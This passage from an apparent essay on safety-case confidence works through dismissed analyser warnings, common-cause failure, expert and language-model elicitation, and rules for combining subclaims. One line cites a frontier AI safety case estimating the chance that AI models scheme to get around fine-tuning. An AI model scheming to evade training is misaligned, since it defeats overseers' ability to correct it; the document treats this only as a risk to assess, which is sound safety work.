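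This does not help when the pieces come from different concerns. Three concerns might each stop the machine for three hours a year. Each passes the four-hour test, but together they stop the machine for nine hours. Combining the confidence figures will not expose the problem. If the assessor is 99% confident that each concern stays within four hours, then confidence that all three do is at least 97%. But the total downtime is what matters to the factory, so the team needs to add up the hours.

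Goemans and colleagues' template includes a claim that the combined risk is acceptable. Where small harms can accumulate, such a claim should set a limit on the total harm, such as "all accepted concerns together stop the machine for less than eight hours a year". To support it, the team has to estimate how much harm each concern does as well as how likely it is to cross a threshold.

### Many occurrences of the same concern

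Even when every exception counts as an impact, the number for one warning differs from the number for 40. Bloomfield and Rushby give no formula for converting between them, but we can derive one from elementary probability. The inputs below are the invented ones from earlier.

For a single warning to have an impact, the reviewer must have dismissed it wrongly and an input must trigger the fault within the year. The probability of both is

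p = 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. The probability that this warning has no impact is 1 − p, or 0.9995.

There is no impact overall only if none of the n warnings has one. If the warnings are independent, meaning that what happens with one says nothing about the others, their probabilities multiply:

confidence = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 40 warnings this is 0.9995⁴⁰, or 0.980, so the doubt is 2.0%. For 10 warnings the doubt is 0.5%, and for 100 it is 4.9%.

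A second formula does not need independence. As in the inequality for the different kinds of doubt, adding up the probabilities gives an upper limit because overlaps count more than once. The doubt is therefore at most np, and

confidence ≥ 1 − np

For 40 warnings, the bound is 0.9800 and multiplying gives 0.9802. For 100, the figures are 0.950 and 0.951. When np is small, the two are so close that an assessor may as well use the bound, which is easier to calculate and defend. But the gap is large for 2,000 warnings, where the bound is 0 and multiplying gives 0.37.

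*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* correctly gives the same bound for combining subclaims, but wrongly states that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. The sum is exact when no two of the events can happen together. For two independent warnings, the chance of at least one impact is 2p − p², slightly less than the sum.

Both formulas are versions of methods that Bloomfield and Rushby once used for whole arguments but no longer recommend for general use. Applying these methods to every step makes confidence fall towards the top of the argument, largely regardless of how the argument works. That objection does not apply to repeated warnings, because all of them have to be harmless, and a team that dismisses more warnings of the same quality should be less confident.

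If p differs between warnings, the bound becomes 1 minus the sum of the individual probabilities. Suppose 35 of the 40 warnings have p = 0.0005. The other five are in code that runs constantly, where a missed fault is almost sure to cause an exception, so they have p = 0.005. The 35 contribute 1.75% to the doubt and the five contribute 2.5%, so rechecking those five would do more good than rechecking all the others.

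### Mistakes with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that wrong dismissals are independent of each other, which is hard to believe when there is a single reviewer. For example, the analyser might warn that a variable may be zero at any time while the program is running, and the reviewer might think this refers only to the value at start-up. The reviewer would then dismiss warning after warning for the same bad reason.

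Suppose there is a 2% chance that the reviewer misunderstood the tool in some such way, and that half of all the dismissals are wrong if so. In that case the probability of an impact from each warning is no longer 0.0005 but 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The assessor works out the doubt for each case and weights it by how likely the case is:

doubt = 0.98 × (1 − 0.9995ⁿ) + 0.02 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

For 40 warnings, the first bracket is 0.0198 and the second is 0.8715, so a reviewer who misunderstood the tool would very likely have let through something that matters. The two parts contribute 0.0194 and 0.0174, so the doubt is 0.0368, or 3.7%, and the confidence is 0.963.

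| Dismissed warnings | Doubt if mistakes are independent | Doubt with the possible misunderstanding | Chance of two or more impacts if independent | Chance of two or more impacts with the possible misunderstanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

If the company accepts at most 5% doubt from this concern, 10 or 40 warnings are acceptable whether or not the assessor accounts for the shared cause, but 100 are acceptable only if the assessor overlooks it. Accounting for the shared cause lowers the largest acceptable number from 102 to 63.

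The misunderstanding accounts for more than half of the doubt with 10 warnings but less than a third with 100, because its contribution can never exceed the 2% chance that it happened. A team with few warnings therefore gains more from checking that the reviewer understands the tool than from reducing the number of warnings. If the chance of a misunderstanding were above about 3.5% instead of 2%, 40 warnings would fail the 5% limit too.

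#### Why the bound seems to fail

The bound 1 − np was supposed to hold without independence, yet for 40 warnings it allowed a doubt of at most 2.0%, and the table now has 3.7%. The bound is still correct, but p has changed. Averaged over both cases, the probability of an impact from one warning is

0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00149

which is three times the original figure. The bound for 40 warnings is then 6.0%, comfortably above 3.7%. An assessor who uses the bound is safe from any pattern of dependence between the warnings, but not from a p that leaves out the bad case.

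The assessor therefore needs to know where the 0.5% error rate came from. If it describes reviewers who understand the tool, the assessor has to add the misunderstanding separately, as above. If it is an average over many reviewers, including some who misunderstood their tools, adding another 2% would count those cases twice.

#### Several failures in the same year

A shared cause raises the chance of several failures by a larger factor than the chance of at least one. For 40 warnings, the possible misunderstanding nearly doubles the chance of at least one impact, but it makes two or more impacts about 60 times as likely, from roughly 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 80.

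Part of this increase comes from the higher average error rate. If mistakes were independent with the same average p of 0.00149, the chance of at least one impact over 40 warnings would be 5.8%, and the chance of two or more would be 0.17%. With the shared cause, the figures are 3.7% and 1.2%. For a given average error rate, a shared cause therefore makes any impact less likely but repeated impacts more likely. In most cases the reviewer understood the tool and nearly all the dismissals are right, but in a few cases about 20 of the 40 are wrong.

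One wrong dismissal is therefore strong evidence that there are others. Before anyone finds a mistake, the chance of a misunderstanding is 2%. If somebody picks a dismissed warning at random and finds that it marks a real fault, the chance rises to

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 67%

and the chance that the next dismissal is also wrong goes from 1.5% to about 34%. A team that finds one such mistake should have somebody else review all the other warnings again. Fixing the one fault and keeping the old number for the remaining 39 would be a serious error.

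Groups of failures matter because engineers often design systems to survive one failure at a time. The controller might recover from an exception in its main program by running a restart routine. If the same reviewer also dismissed a real warning about the restart routine, the controller may have no way to recover. Similarly, Lagos and Ávila (2026) point out in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that two systems with the same number of failed components can have very different remaining lifetimes, depending on which components failed. A count of missed faults is thus only a rough guide to the harm they can do.

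#### Models of common-cause failure

Safety engineers call this common-cause failure and have long modeled it. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) describes one such model, the binomial failure rate model. Each component can fail on its own at a fixed rate. Occasionally an outside shock, such as a flood, strikes all the components, and each then fails with the same probability, independently of the rest. An extended version, the Atwood model, adds "lethal" shocks that cause every component to fail.

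The calculation for the reviewer has the same structure. The dismissals correspond to the components, and the misunderstanding corresponds to the shock. If the reviewer has the misunderstanding, half of the dismissals are wrong. A lethal shock would make every dismissal wrong. The main difference is that floods arrive at random during a plant's life, whereas the uncertainty about the reviewer is epistemic, so the team can reduce it by finding out more.

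The calculation above leaves out a second shared cause. It assumes that each missed fault has an independent 10% chance of causing an exception, but one broken sensor that starts sending absurd values could trigger several faults within a second. An assessor who thinks this likely can add the broken sensor as another shock in the same way.

Nuclear regulators estimate such effects from records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data that Idaho National Laboratory collects for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The basic measure, the alpha factor, is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of similar components fail together. For one class of motor-driven pumps, two pumps fail together in an estimated 1.07% of failure events. The estimate is 1.94% for failures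 with a human cause, such as a bad procedure or poor maintenance, and 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or vibration.

These figures do not apply to software reviewers, and across all equipment the starting estimate for human causes is slightly lower than the general one. But a company that audits its reviews could use the same method, counting how often one wrong dismissal was accompanied by others, though it would need many audits. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events in the nuclear data fell from 164 in the five years to 2001 to 13 in the four years to 2020, and they expect estimation to keep getting harder for lack of failures.

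#### One entry for the whole group

Because the 40 warnings share a cause, the team should record them as one concern with one number. Recording 40 concerns at 0.9995 each and multiplying the figures would give 0.980, which doesn't account for the misunderstanding. Correcting each figure to the average, 0.99851, before multiplying would give 0.942, which is too pessimistic. The team can get 0.963 only by assessing the group as a whole.

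The choice between the two descriptions of the number also matters here. Suppose "negligible" means that the chance of an impact is below 5%. If the reviewer understood the tool, the chance is 2.0% for 40 warnings and 4.9% for 100, both negligible. If the reviewer did not, the chance is far above 5% in both cases. An assessor who reports confidence that the risk is negligible would therefore write 0.98 for both 40 and 100 warnings. An assessor who reports confidence of no impact would write 0.963 for 40 and 0.932 for 100, and would reject the 100 warnings.

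## Estimating the number and writing its justification

The figure of 0.963 for the 40 warnings depends on four invented inputs, including a 2% chance that the reviewer misunderstood the analyser. In a real argument, the team would have to explain where each input came from, because an assessor can quickly check the arithmetic but can't check an unexplained 2%.

Bloomfield and Rushby prescribe no format for the written justification and give no example, only the three things it should consider: likelihood of harm, maximum severity and number of instances. One workable order is:

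1. the concern, as a statement that could be true
2. the event that would count as an impact, its period, and the claim it would make false
3. the route to harm, meaning everything that has to go wrong before the worst outcome
4. the evidence for each step of the route that the number covers
5. the number of instances, and any cause they share
6. the resulting number, with a range
7. who judged it, and how
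8. what would change it

The last two entries go beyond Bloomfield and Rushby's list of three, but they fit the rest of the method. Confidence figures are subjective judgments, so a reader needs to know whose they are. Assessors can judge more easily whether the argument is indefeasible if the team has written down what new information would change the verdict. The number comes late in the list because someone who starts by writing "0.99" will tend to find reasons for it.

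### A specimen for the 40 warnings

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Concern | At least one of the 40 dismissed warnings marks a real fault. |
| Impact | A runtime exception occurs at one of the 40 places in the first year of service, on any machine that uses the controller. This would falsify "the code raises no runtime exceptions in its first year of service". |
| Route to harm | The reviewer dismisses a real warning, an input triggers the fault, the program stops, the separate circuit fails to cut the power, and a motor injures someone. The number covers the route as far as the exception. Step 3 of the argument covers the rest. |
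| Evidence on wrong dismissals | A separate team rechecked 600 earlier dismissals, made by 15 reviewers, with a more powerful analyser. It found none wrong. Error rate used: 0.5%, a cautious reading of this record. |
| Evidence on triggering | Engineers found 30 similar faults in earlier products after release. Three had caused an exception within a year, which gives 10%. With so few faults, anything from 5% to 20% is plausible. |
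| Instances and shared cause | There are 40 warnings and one reviewer. For 20 of them, the verdict depends on whether "may be zero" means at start-up or at any time. If the reviewer misread this, the team assumes that all 20 are real. Chance of a misreading: 2%, plausibly 1% to 5%. |
| Number | Confidence of no impact: 0.963. Range: 0.91 to 0.99. |
| Judged by | Three engineers from other projects judged the chance of a misreading. They estimated separately, compared reasons and estimated again. The reviewer took no part. |
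| What would change it | A wrong dismissal, a new version of the analyser, or a longer service life. A recheck of five dismissals that finds no mistake would raise the number to about 0.98. |

The ends of the range come from setting all the uncertain inputs to their worst or best plausible values at once. At the worst end the doubt is 8.7%, well over the 5% that the company accepts. A single input can also push the doubt over the limit. With the other inputs unchanged, a 5% chance of a misreading gives a doubt of 6.3%, and a 20% chance of triggering gives 5.8%. So the concern passes at 3.7%, but not comfortably, and an assessor who saw only the 0.963 would not know that.

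The last entry gives an easy way to reduce the doubt. If the reviewer misread the analyser, half of the dismissals are wrong, and five picked at random would all be correct only about once in 32 times. Finding that all five are correct would therefore cut the chance of a misreading from 2% to below 0.1%, and the doubt to about 2.0%. Even with a 20% chance of triggering, the doubt would be only 4.0%. This works only if the second engineer doesn't share the misreading, so that engineer should have learned the tool elsewhere.

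Now compare a justification of the kind that busy people write:

> An experienced engineer reviewed the 40 remaining warnings and found them to be false alarms. Problems are very unlikely and any impact would be limited. We are very confident (0.99).

The text mentions likelihood, severity and the number of warnings, so it would pass a quick check against Bloomfield and Rushby's three requirements. But it specifies no event or period, so nobody could show that the 0.99 was wrong. "Limited" leaves out the route to harm, which ends with a motor injuring someone. "Experienced" describes a person, but the reader needs an error rate. The text doesn't make clear whether 0.99 applies to each of the 40 warnings or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the doubt for the group is 33%.

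The paragraph also omits the possibility of a mistake that might affect many warnings at once, although one person reviewed them all. In the full specimen, that possibility alone adds 1.7 percentage points to the doubt, more than the total of 1% claimed here. The reader can't tell whether the reviewer also chose the number. And because no entry lists what would change the number, somebody will probably copy the paragraph into the file for the next release, when there are 60 warnings and a different reviewer.

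### What a clean record supports

The recheck of 600 dismissals found no errors, but this does not make the error rate zero. If the true rate is q and mistakes are independent, the chance of finding none in 600 is (1 − q)⁶⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − q)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 / 600 = 0.5%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n cases without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If the failure rate were above 0.5%, a run this long without a failure would occur less than one time in 20.

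The alternative is to start with a prior, a spread of belief over possible error rates, and update it. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. After the recheck, the average of the updated belief is

(wrong + 1) / (checked + 2) = 1 / 602 ≈ 0.17%

This is the probability that the next dismissal is wrong, for an assessor who began with that prior. It is also consistent with the result that, after n hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next 600 dismissals are all correct is 601/1,201, or 50%. For the next 40 it is 601/641, or 94%.

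The 0.5% bound and the 0.17% average do not conflict, since the uniform prior also leaves 95% of the updated belief below 0.5%. The bound shows how high the error rate could plausibly be, while the average shows how likely the next mistake is. A confidence figure is a subjective probability, so the average is normally the right input and the bound belongs in the range. Using 0.17% instead of 0.5% lowers the doubt for the 40 warnings from 3.7% to 2.4%.

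The specimen uses 0.5% anyway, and a team that does this should write down why. A decent reason is that the record may be too favourable, because the more powerful analyser could have missed a few faults itself and the new warnings could be harder to judge than the old ones. The average also depends on the prior. The uniform prior in effect adds two imaginary cases, one right and one wrong. Another common prior adds half a case of each, which halves the average to 0.08%. A team should not put the pessimistic end of every input into the calculation and call the result its confidence, because that gives the 8.7%, which nobody on the team believes.

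If the recheck had found one wrong dismissal among the 600, the average would have doubled to 0.33%, and the 95% bound would have risen to about 0.8%.

### When past cases are a poor guide

These formulas assume that the 40 new dismissals resemble the 600 old ones, which is often only partly true. Suppose that 120 of the old dismissals concerned code that drives motors and the rest concerned logging and displays. For new warnings in the motor code, the team should probably use only the 120, which raises the bound to 2.5% and the average to 0.8%.

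The bound also depends on how many wrong dismissals the recheck would catch. If it would catch only 80% of them, 600 rechecked cases count as about 480, and the bound becomes 0.62%. A year in service without exceptions is a much weaker check, because most missed faults would not have appeared by then. Selective rechecking can be even worse. A company that rechecks only the products that never failed in the field will find few errors however careless its reviewers are, for the same reason that the returning bombers had few holes in their engines.

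Mistakes with a shared cause further reduce the number of independent cases. The 600 dismissals came from 15 reviewers with 40 each, and a reviewer who misread the analyser would have done so for the whole batch. There are therefore only 15 cases, not 600, for estimating how often reviewers misread the analyser. The uniform prior gives an average of 1/17, or 5.9%, and the doubt for the 40 warnings would be 7.0%, which is over the limit.

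That 5.9% is hard to take seriously, though, because with only 15 cases it depends mostly on the prior. The prior puts the expected share of reviewers who misread their tools at half, before any cases are examined. Anyone who knows the reviewers, their training and the analyser's manual can make a better estimate. The 2% in the specimen therefore has to come mainly from judgment.

In a footnote about assumptions, Bloomfield and Rushby allow some estimates to be purely subjective and others to combine data, analysis and judgment. They suggest that the combined estimates should perhaps become subarguments. It would also make sense to turn a residual concern into a subargument if its table entries grow to several pages.

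### Asking people for probabilities

*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) lists reliance on a single expert and forced consensus among the common ways to get bad judgments. The easiest methods, asking the most senior engineer or keeping everyone in a room until they agree, have these problems. Researchers have developed several protocols to avoid them.

| Protocol | What the experts do | Where the final figure comes from |
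| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Give anonymous written estimates and reasons, read a summary of everyone's, and revise over several rounds | The average or median of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework) | Judge privately, then discuss with a facilitator | A distribution that the group agrees an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion |
| Cooke's classical method | Give ranges for the question and for test questions whose answers the organiser knows | A weighted average that favours experts who did well on the test questions |
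| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Estimate privately, discuss the differences, then estimate privately again | The average of the second estimates |

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and mentions a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that used several hundred experts over several years. Nobody will run a study that large for 40 warnings. IDEA scales down best, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate how much AI helps attackers. For the controller, three engineers could do it in an afternoon. Suppose their first estimates of the chance of a misreading are 1%, 2% and 5%. The engineer who said 5% explains that the manual is ambiguous, another points out that the reviewer took the vendor's course, and their second estimates are 1%, 2% and 3%, which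 average 2%. The specimen keeps the wider first-round range of 1% to 5%, because an afternoon's conversation shouldn't make the team much more certain.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Roger Cooke, who developed the classical method, worked with Marti and Mazzuchi to analyse answers from 530 experts on 580 quantities in their own fields whose true values were known. Compared with the usual shortcut of averaging the experts' best guesses, combining their full ranges and then taking the middle of the result improved the predictions by 46%. Giving more weight to experts who did well on the test questions raised the improvement to 65%. Asking for ranges is therefore worthwhile even if the team needs only one number. A company that audits its reviews can easily find test questions, such as how many of last year's dismissals the auditors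 overturned.

Reputation is a poor substitute for such a test. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Adding more experts does not always help either. According to Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, extreme errors in experts' best guesses appear to be so common that the average may never stabilise, however many people contribute. Probabilities are less prone to this problem because they cannot exceed 1. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts to estimate probabilities as well as numbers of attackers, attempts and losses, and the estimates of numbers varied far more than the probabilities.

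Even so, competent panels can disagree badly about probabilities. Lorenz and Fritz compared two groups of human security experts' estimates of how likely attackers were to develop working malware with an AI model's help. The estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A difference that large is tolerable when the answers lie between 30% and 80%. But for a residual concern, where the total doubt is 3.7% and the limit is 5%, an error a tenth as large would change the verdict.

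People who dislike giving percentages can use words first. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested a scale with a representative number for each term: certain (1.0), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). They meant it for judging the weight of evidence. It is too coarse for residual concerns, because the doubt jumps from 1% at "very confident" to 10% at "confident", and the company's limit of 5% lies between them. The problem is worse for single warnings. An engineer would surely call a 0.9995 chance of no impact "very confident", but recording it as 0.99 would multiply the doubt by 20. The words are useful for finding out whether two people roughly agree, but somebody should then ask for the number.

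### Language models as a panel

Since human panels are slow, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried replacing the experts with a language model. The paper ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of all the answers, and estimated again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

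The paper tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had known outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that its percentages matched the actual frequencies more closely, even though the humans' last forecasts could draw on more than six months of extra news. However, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example by answering 40% every time when 40% of the events happen.

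This panel produced the eight estimates for objections to a safety argument, which ranged from 19% (AI models scheming to get around fine-tuning) to 73% (attackers' own datasets undermining the evaluation). Ten runs of the process for each objection gave standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points, which the paper presents as a sign of consistency.

An outsider can rerun the procedure and check whether the developer reported it honestly, which is a real benefit. The weighting is harder to defend, because it treats a copy that never changes its answer as more credible, when that copy may have ignored a good argument. The questions are also a problem. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" specifies no event or period, so nobody can ever score the 69% that the panel gave it. Success on Metaculus, where every question has a definite outcome, is weak evidence that such estimates are accurate.

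Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models on a task closer to risk assessment. Five simulated experts used the results of other AI agents to predict how often a given agent would succeed at a set of security tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the mean of the other results. Accuracy depended on the briefing. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between the predictions and the true results vanished or turned negative. A team that asks a model about the team's 40 warnings should therefore supply the warnings, the reviewer's notes and the record of past reviews.

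The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Murray and colleagues ran human and simulated panels side by side and found that the two gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts were less uncertain. They advise against using the simulated experts' exact numbers for decisions yet.

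The written reasons may be the most useful part of an estimate. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's experiments, both simulated panels gave much lower figures than human experts for the ransom that victims pay. The written reasons showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the briefing's 30% chance of payment by its average payment of $550,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. A clearer question removed most of the gap. A human team could misread its own concern in the same way, for example by recording the chance that a fault exists and triggers instead of the chance that it triggers if it exists.

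### Why agreement is weak evidence

Ten runs that all give estimates near 70% show that the procedure is stable, but 70% could still be wrong. Every run uses the same model, so a mistake the model learned in training will recur each time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement between a model's repeated runs predicted correctness only weakly, across 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the agreed answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, although its runs agreed less often. These models are old, but an exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence.

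Giving one model different expert roles adds less variety to the estimates than using different models. Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after one exchange of views. Different models given the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between models, not from the final consensus.

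Different models are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In the same paper, more accurate models had more errors in common, so improving the models will not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The best model was as accurate as the bookmakers, but the average of all seven forecasts was barely more accurate than a typical model's.

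Discussion can still help. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models estimated physical quantities and predicted experts' verdicts on research papers. The answer each group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. Afterwards, the models mostly repeated the agreed answer, and did so exactly for 82 of the 100 papers, so their final answers should not count as three separate opinions. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave models the starting answers of people in 100 real discussion groups. In matched comparisons, the models reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not track accuracy. The two results are compatible, because discussion can improve an answer even when the level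 of final agreement is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### How well models forecast now

Language models have become far better forecasters since GPT-4o-mini. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

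It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to residual concerns. Many of the benchmark questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. Dismissed warnings have no market price for a forecaster to use. Good Judgment also objects, in *Not So Fast*, that questions about football or temperature records are unlike the problems with little data that decision-makers bring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this objection, but the 40 warnings are exactly the kind of low-data problem it describes.

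Estimating a residual concern also often requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a fault triggers if it exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The experts interviewed for the article expected models to improve gradually on these questions, and thought they were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

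Residual concerns also tend to involve smaller probabilities than most forecasting questions, so estimating them takes someone who can tell 1% from 5%. By the rule of three, a team would need about 300 forecasts of 1%, with none of the events happening, to be 95% confident that such events occur no more than 1% of the time. The 100 Metaculus questions could not have shown this, and few companies have enough audited reviews to test their own experts that way. For the controller's reviewer, having a second engineer recheck five dismissals would be quicker than any panel and would teach the team more.

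## Carrying the number up to the top claim

The 0.963 for the 40 warnings is the probability that none of them causes an exception in the first year. The company wants to know whether the controller is safe, and that claim is two steps further up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby say only that assessors should propagate the number up to that claim "in the usual way", but their 2025 method contains several ways that fit this description. For the claim "no runtime exceptions" alone, these give results from 0.92 to 0.99.

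### What happens at each step

The calculation starts at the leaves and moves up one step at a time. For each step, the assessor works out

conf(parent) = k × h(subclaims) × conf(sideclaim)

Here "conf" is short for confidence, and h combines the subclaims in a way that depends on how they support the parent. The factor k allows for doubt about the inference itself and is 1 unless the assessor has reason to change it. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a step has a single subclaim at 0.8, a sideclaim at 0.9 and a k of 0.95, so confidence in the parent is 0.684.

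Step 1 of the controller's argument only reports what the evidence is, so its conclusion normally gets a confidence of 1. For step 2, the assessor has to estimate how likely that step's conclusion is, given that report.

To choose h, Bloomfield and Rushby picture a rectangle containing every scenario in which the parent claim might be false. They call each scenario a concern, which is a narrower use of the word than in "residual concern". They colour the area that each subclaim rules out. Confidence in the parent claim is the coloured share of the rectangle, measured by probability, and the rest is doubt. They need several rules because the coloured areas can overlap, lie side by side or sit one inside another.

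### The rules for combining subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step with three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the parent | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
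| All must be true, and each builds on the one before | Conditional chain, here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the possible cases | Weighted average, here with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| The strongest already rules out everything the others do | Largest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each supports the parent in a different way, and they are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

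(Bloomfield and Rushby print the weighted sum with 0.85 and 0.8 swapped, which would give 0.860. Their result of 0.865 needs the weights in the order shown here.)

For the same three inputs, the doubt about the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the rule, so choosing the rule deserves more effort than refining the inputs. One way to choose is to ask what would happen to the parent claim if one of the subclaims were false.

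#### When the parent needs every subclaim

If one false subclaim makes the parent false, the parent is true only when all the subclaims are. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their individual probabilities. If nobody knows how the subclaims are related, the sum of the doubts about them is still an upper limit on the doubt about the parent, as it was for the 40 warnings.

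Bloomfield and Rushby once used these two rules at every step, and in their 2022 report they showed how quickly confidence then falls. Suppose every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and every leaf has a confidence of 0.99. Multiplying gives 0.96 one level up and 0.85 at the second level. By their calculation, it gives 0.52 at the third and 0.07 at the fourth, where the argument has 256 leaves. With the sum of doubts, confidence at the fourth level is 0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the same problem in a fragment of an argument with only seven components, each of which needed about 99.3% confidence for the overall confidence to reach 95%.

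The result also depends only on the leaves, so a team could rearrange everything above them and get the same figure. If the team replaces one big inference with two smaller, better justified ones, it adds leaves and the calculated confidence falls. Yet DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires such intermediate steps at its stricter levels. Developers there have to connect the code to the overall requirements through detailed requirements instead of directly. The 2022 report let assessors correct for this drop in confidence by hand with a factor like k.

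This is why Bloomfield and Rushby rejected both rules for general use. They kept them for steps where all the subclaims must hold, and for finding weak spots, since both are sensitive to a single low number.

#### When subclaims back each other up

Suppose a team is 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from static analysis, that a program has no unreachable code. Testing leaves a 5% doubt. If the two methods miss things independently, static analysis removes 90% of that doubt. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

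Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this departs from the logic of the argument. The argument is sound only if the assessors accept both subclaims as true, but when they calculate confidence, either method can make up for a gap in the other.

The combined confidence depends heavily on whether the subclaims are independent, particularly when confidence in each is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent. Otherwise, the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both rule out the same scenarios, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. Taking the largest confidence gives the lower end of this range. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule except as a cautious estimate for teams that cannot justify independence.

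The sideclaim, that the two methods are diverse enough, can distort the result. With 90% confidence in it, the formula gives 0.995 × 0.90, or 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to show that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gave by itself, and a second line of evidence should not make anyone less confident. The formula treats the parent as false whenever the sideclaim is false, whereas testing would still support it. Allowing for that gives

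0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905

or 99%. Multiplying by the sideclaim therefore gives a safe lower limit, which may be far too low.

#### When each subclaim covers part of the cases

A weighted average is right if exactly one of several situations will arise and each subclaim deals with one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's example has two hazards and three situations: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both together. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three situations don't overlap and cover every case gives 89.6%.

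The weighted average is a probability only if the weights are probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention weighting by importance or risk, but an average weighted that way is not a probability. The situations also have to be mutually exclusive. If a machine is almost certain to meet both hazards in its first year, nearly all the weight goes to the third situation, and confidence is close to 80%. An assessor who instead made one subclaim per hazard and averaged the confidence in each would get a figure between 90% and 95%, which is too high because the machine has to survive both.

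If a parent claim needs all its subclaims to be true, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, which has a probability of 0.8 in the table. The last three rules all give higher values, so they make sense only where the parent can be true even if a subclaim is false.

### A chain of claims

The conditional chain applies when each subclaim assumes that the previous one holds. In the plan for novel cyberattacks from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the parent claim is that detection (one day), revising the safety argument (five days) and removing the AI system (one day) take at most seven days in total. The paper gives the three subclaims illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%.

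The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. Multiplying gives

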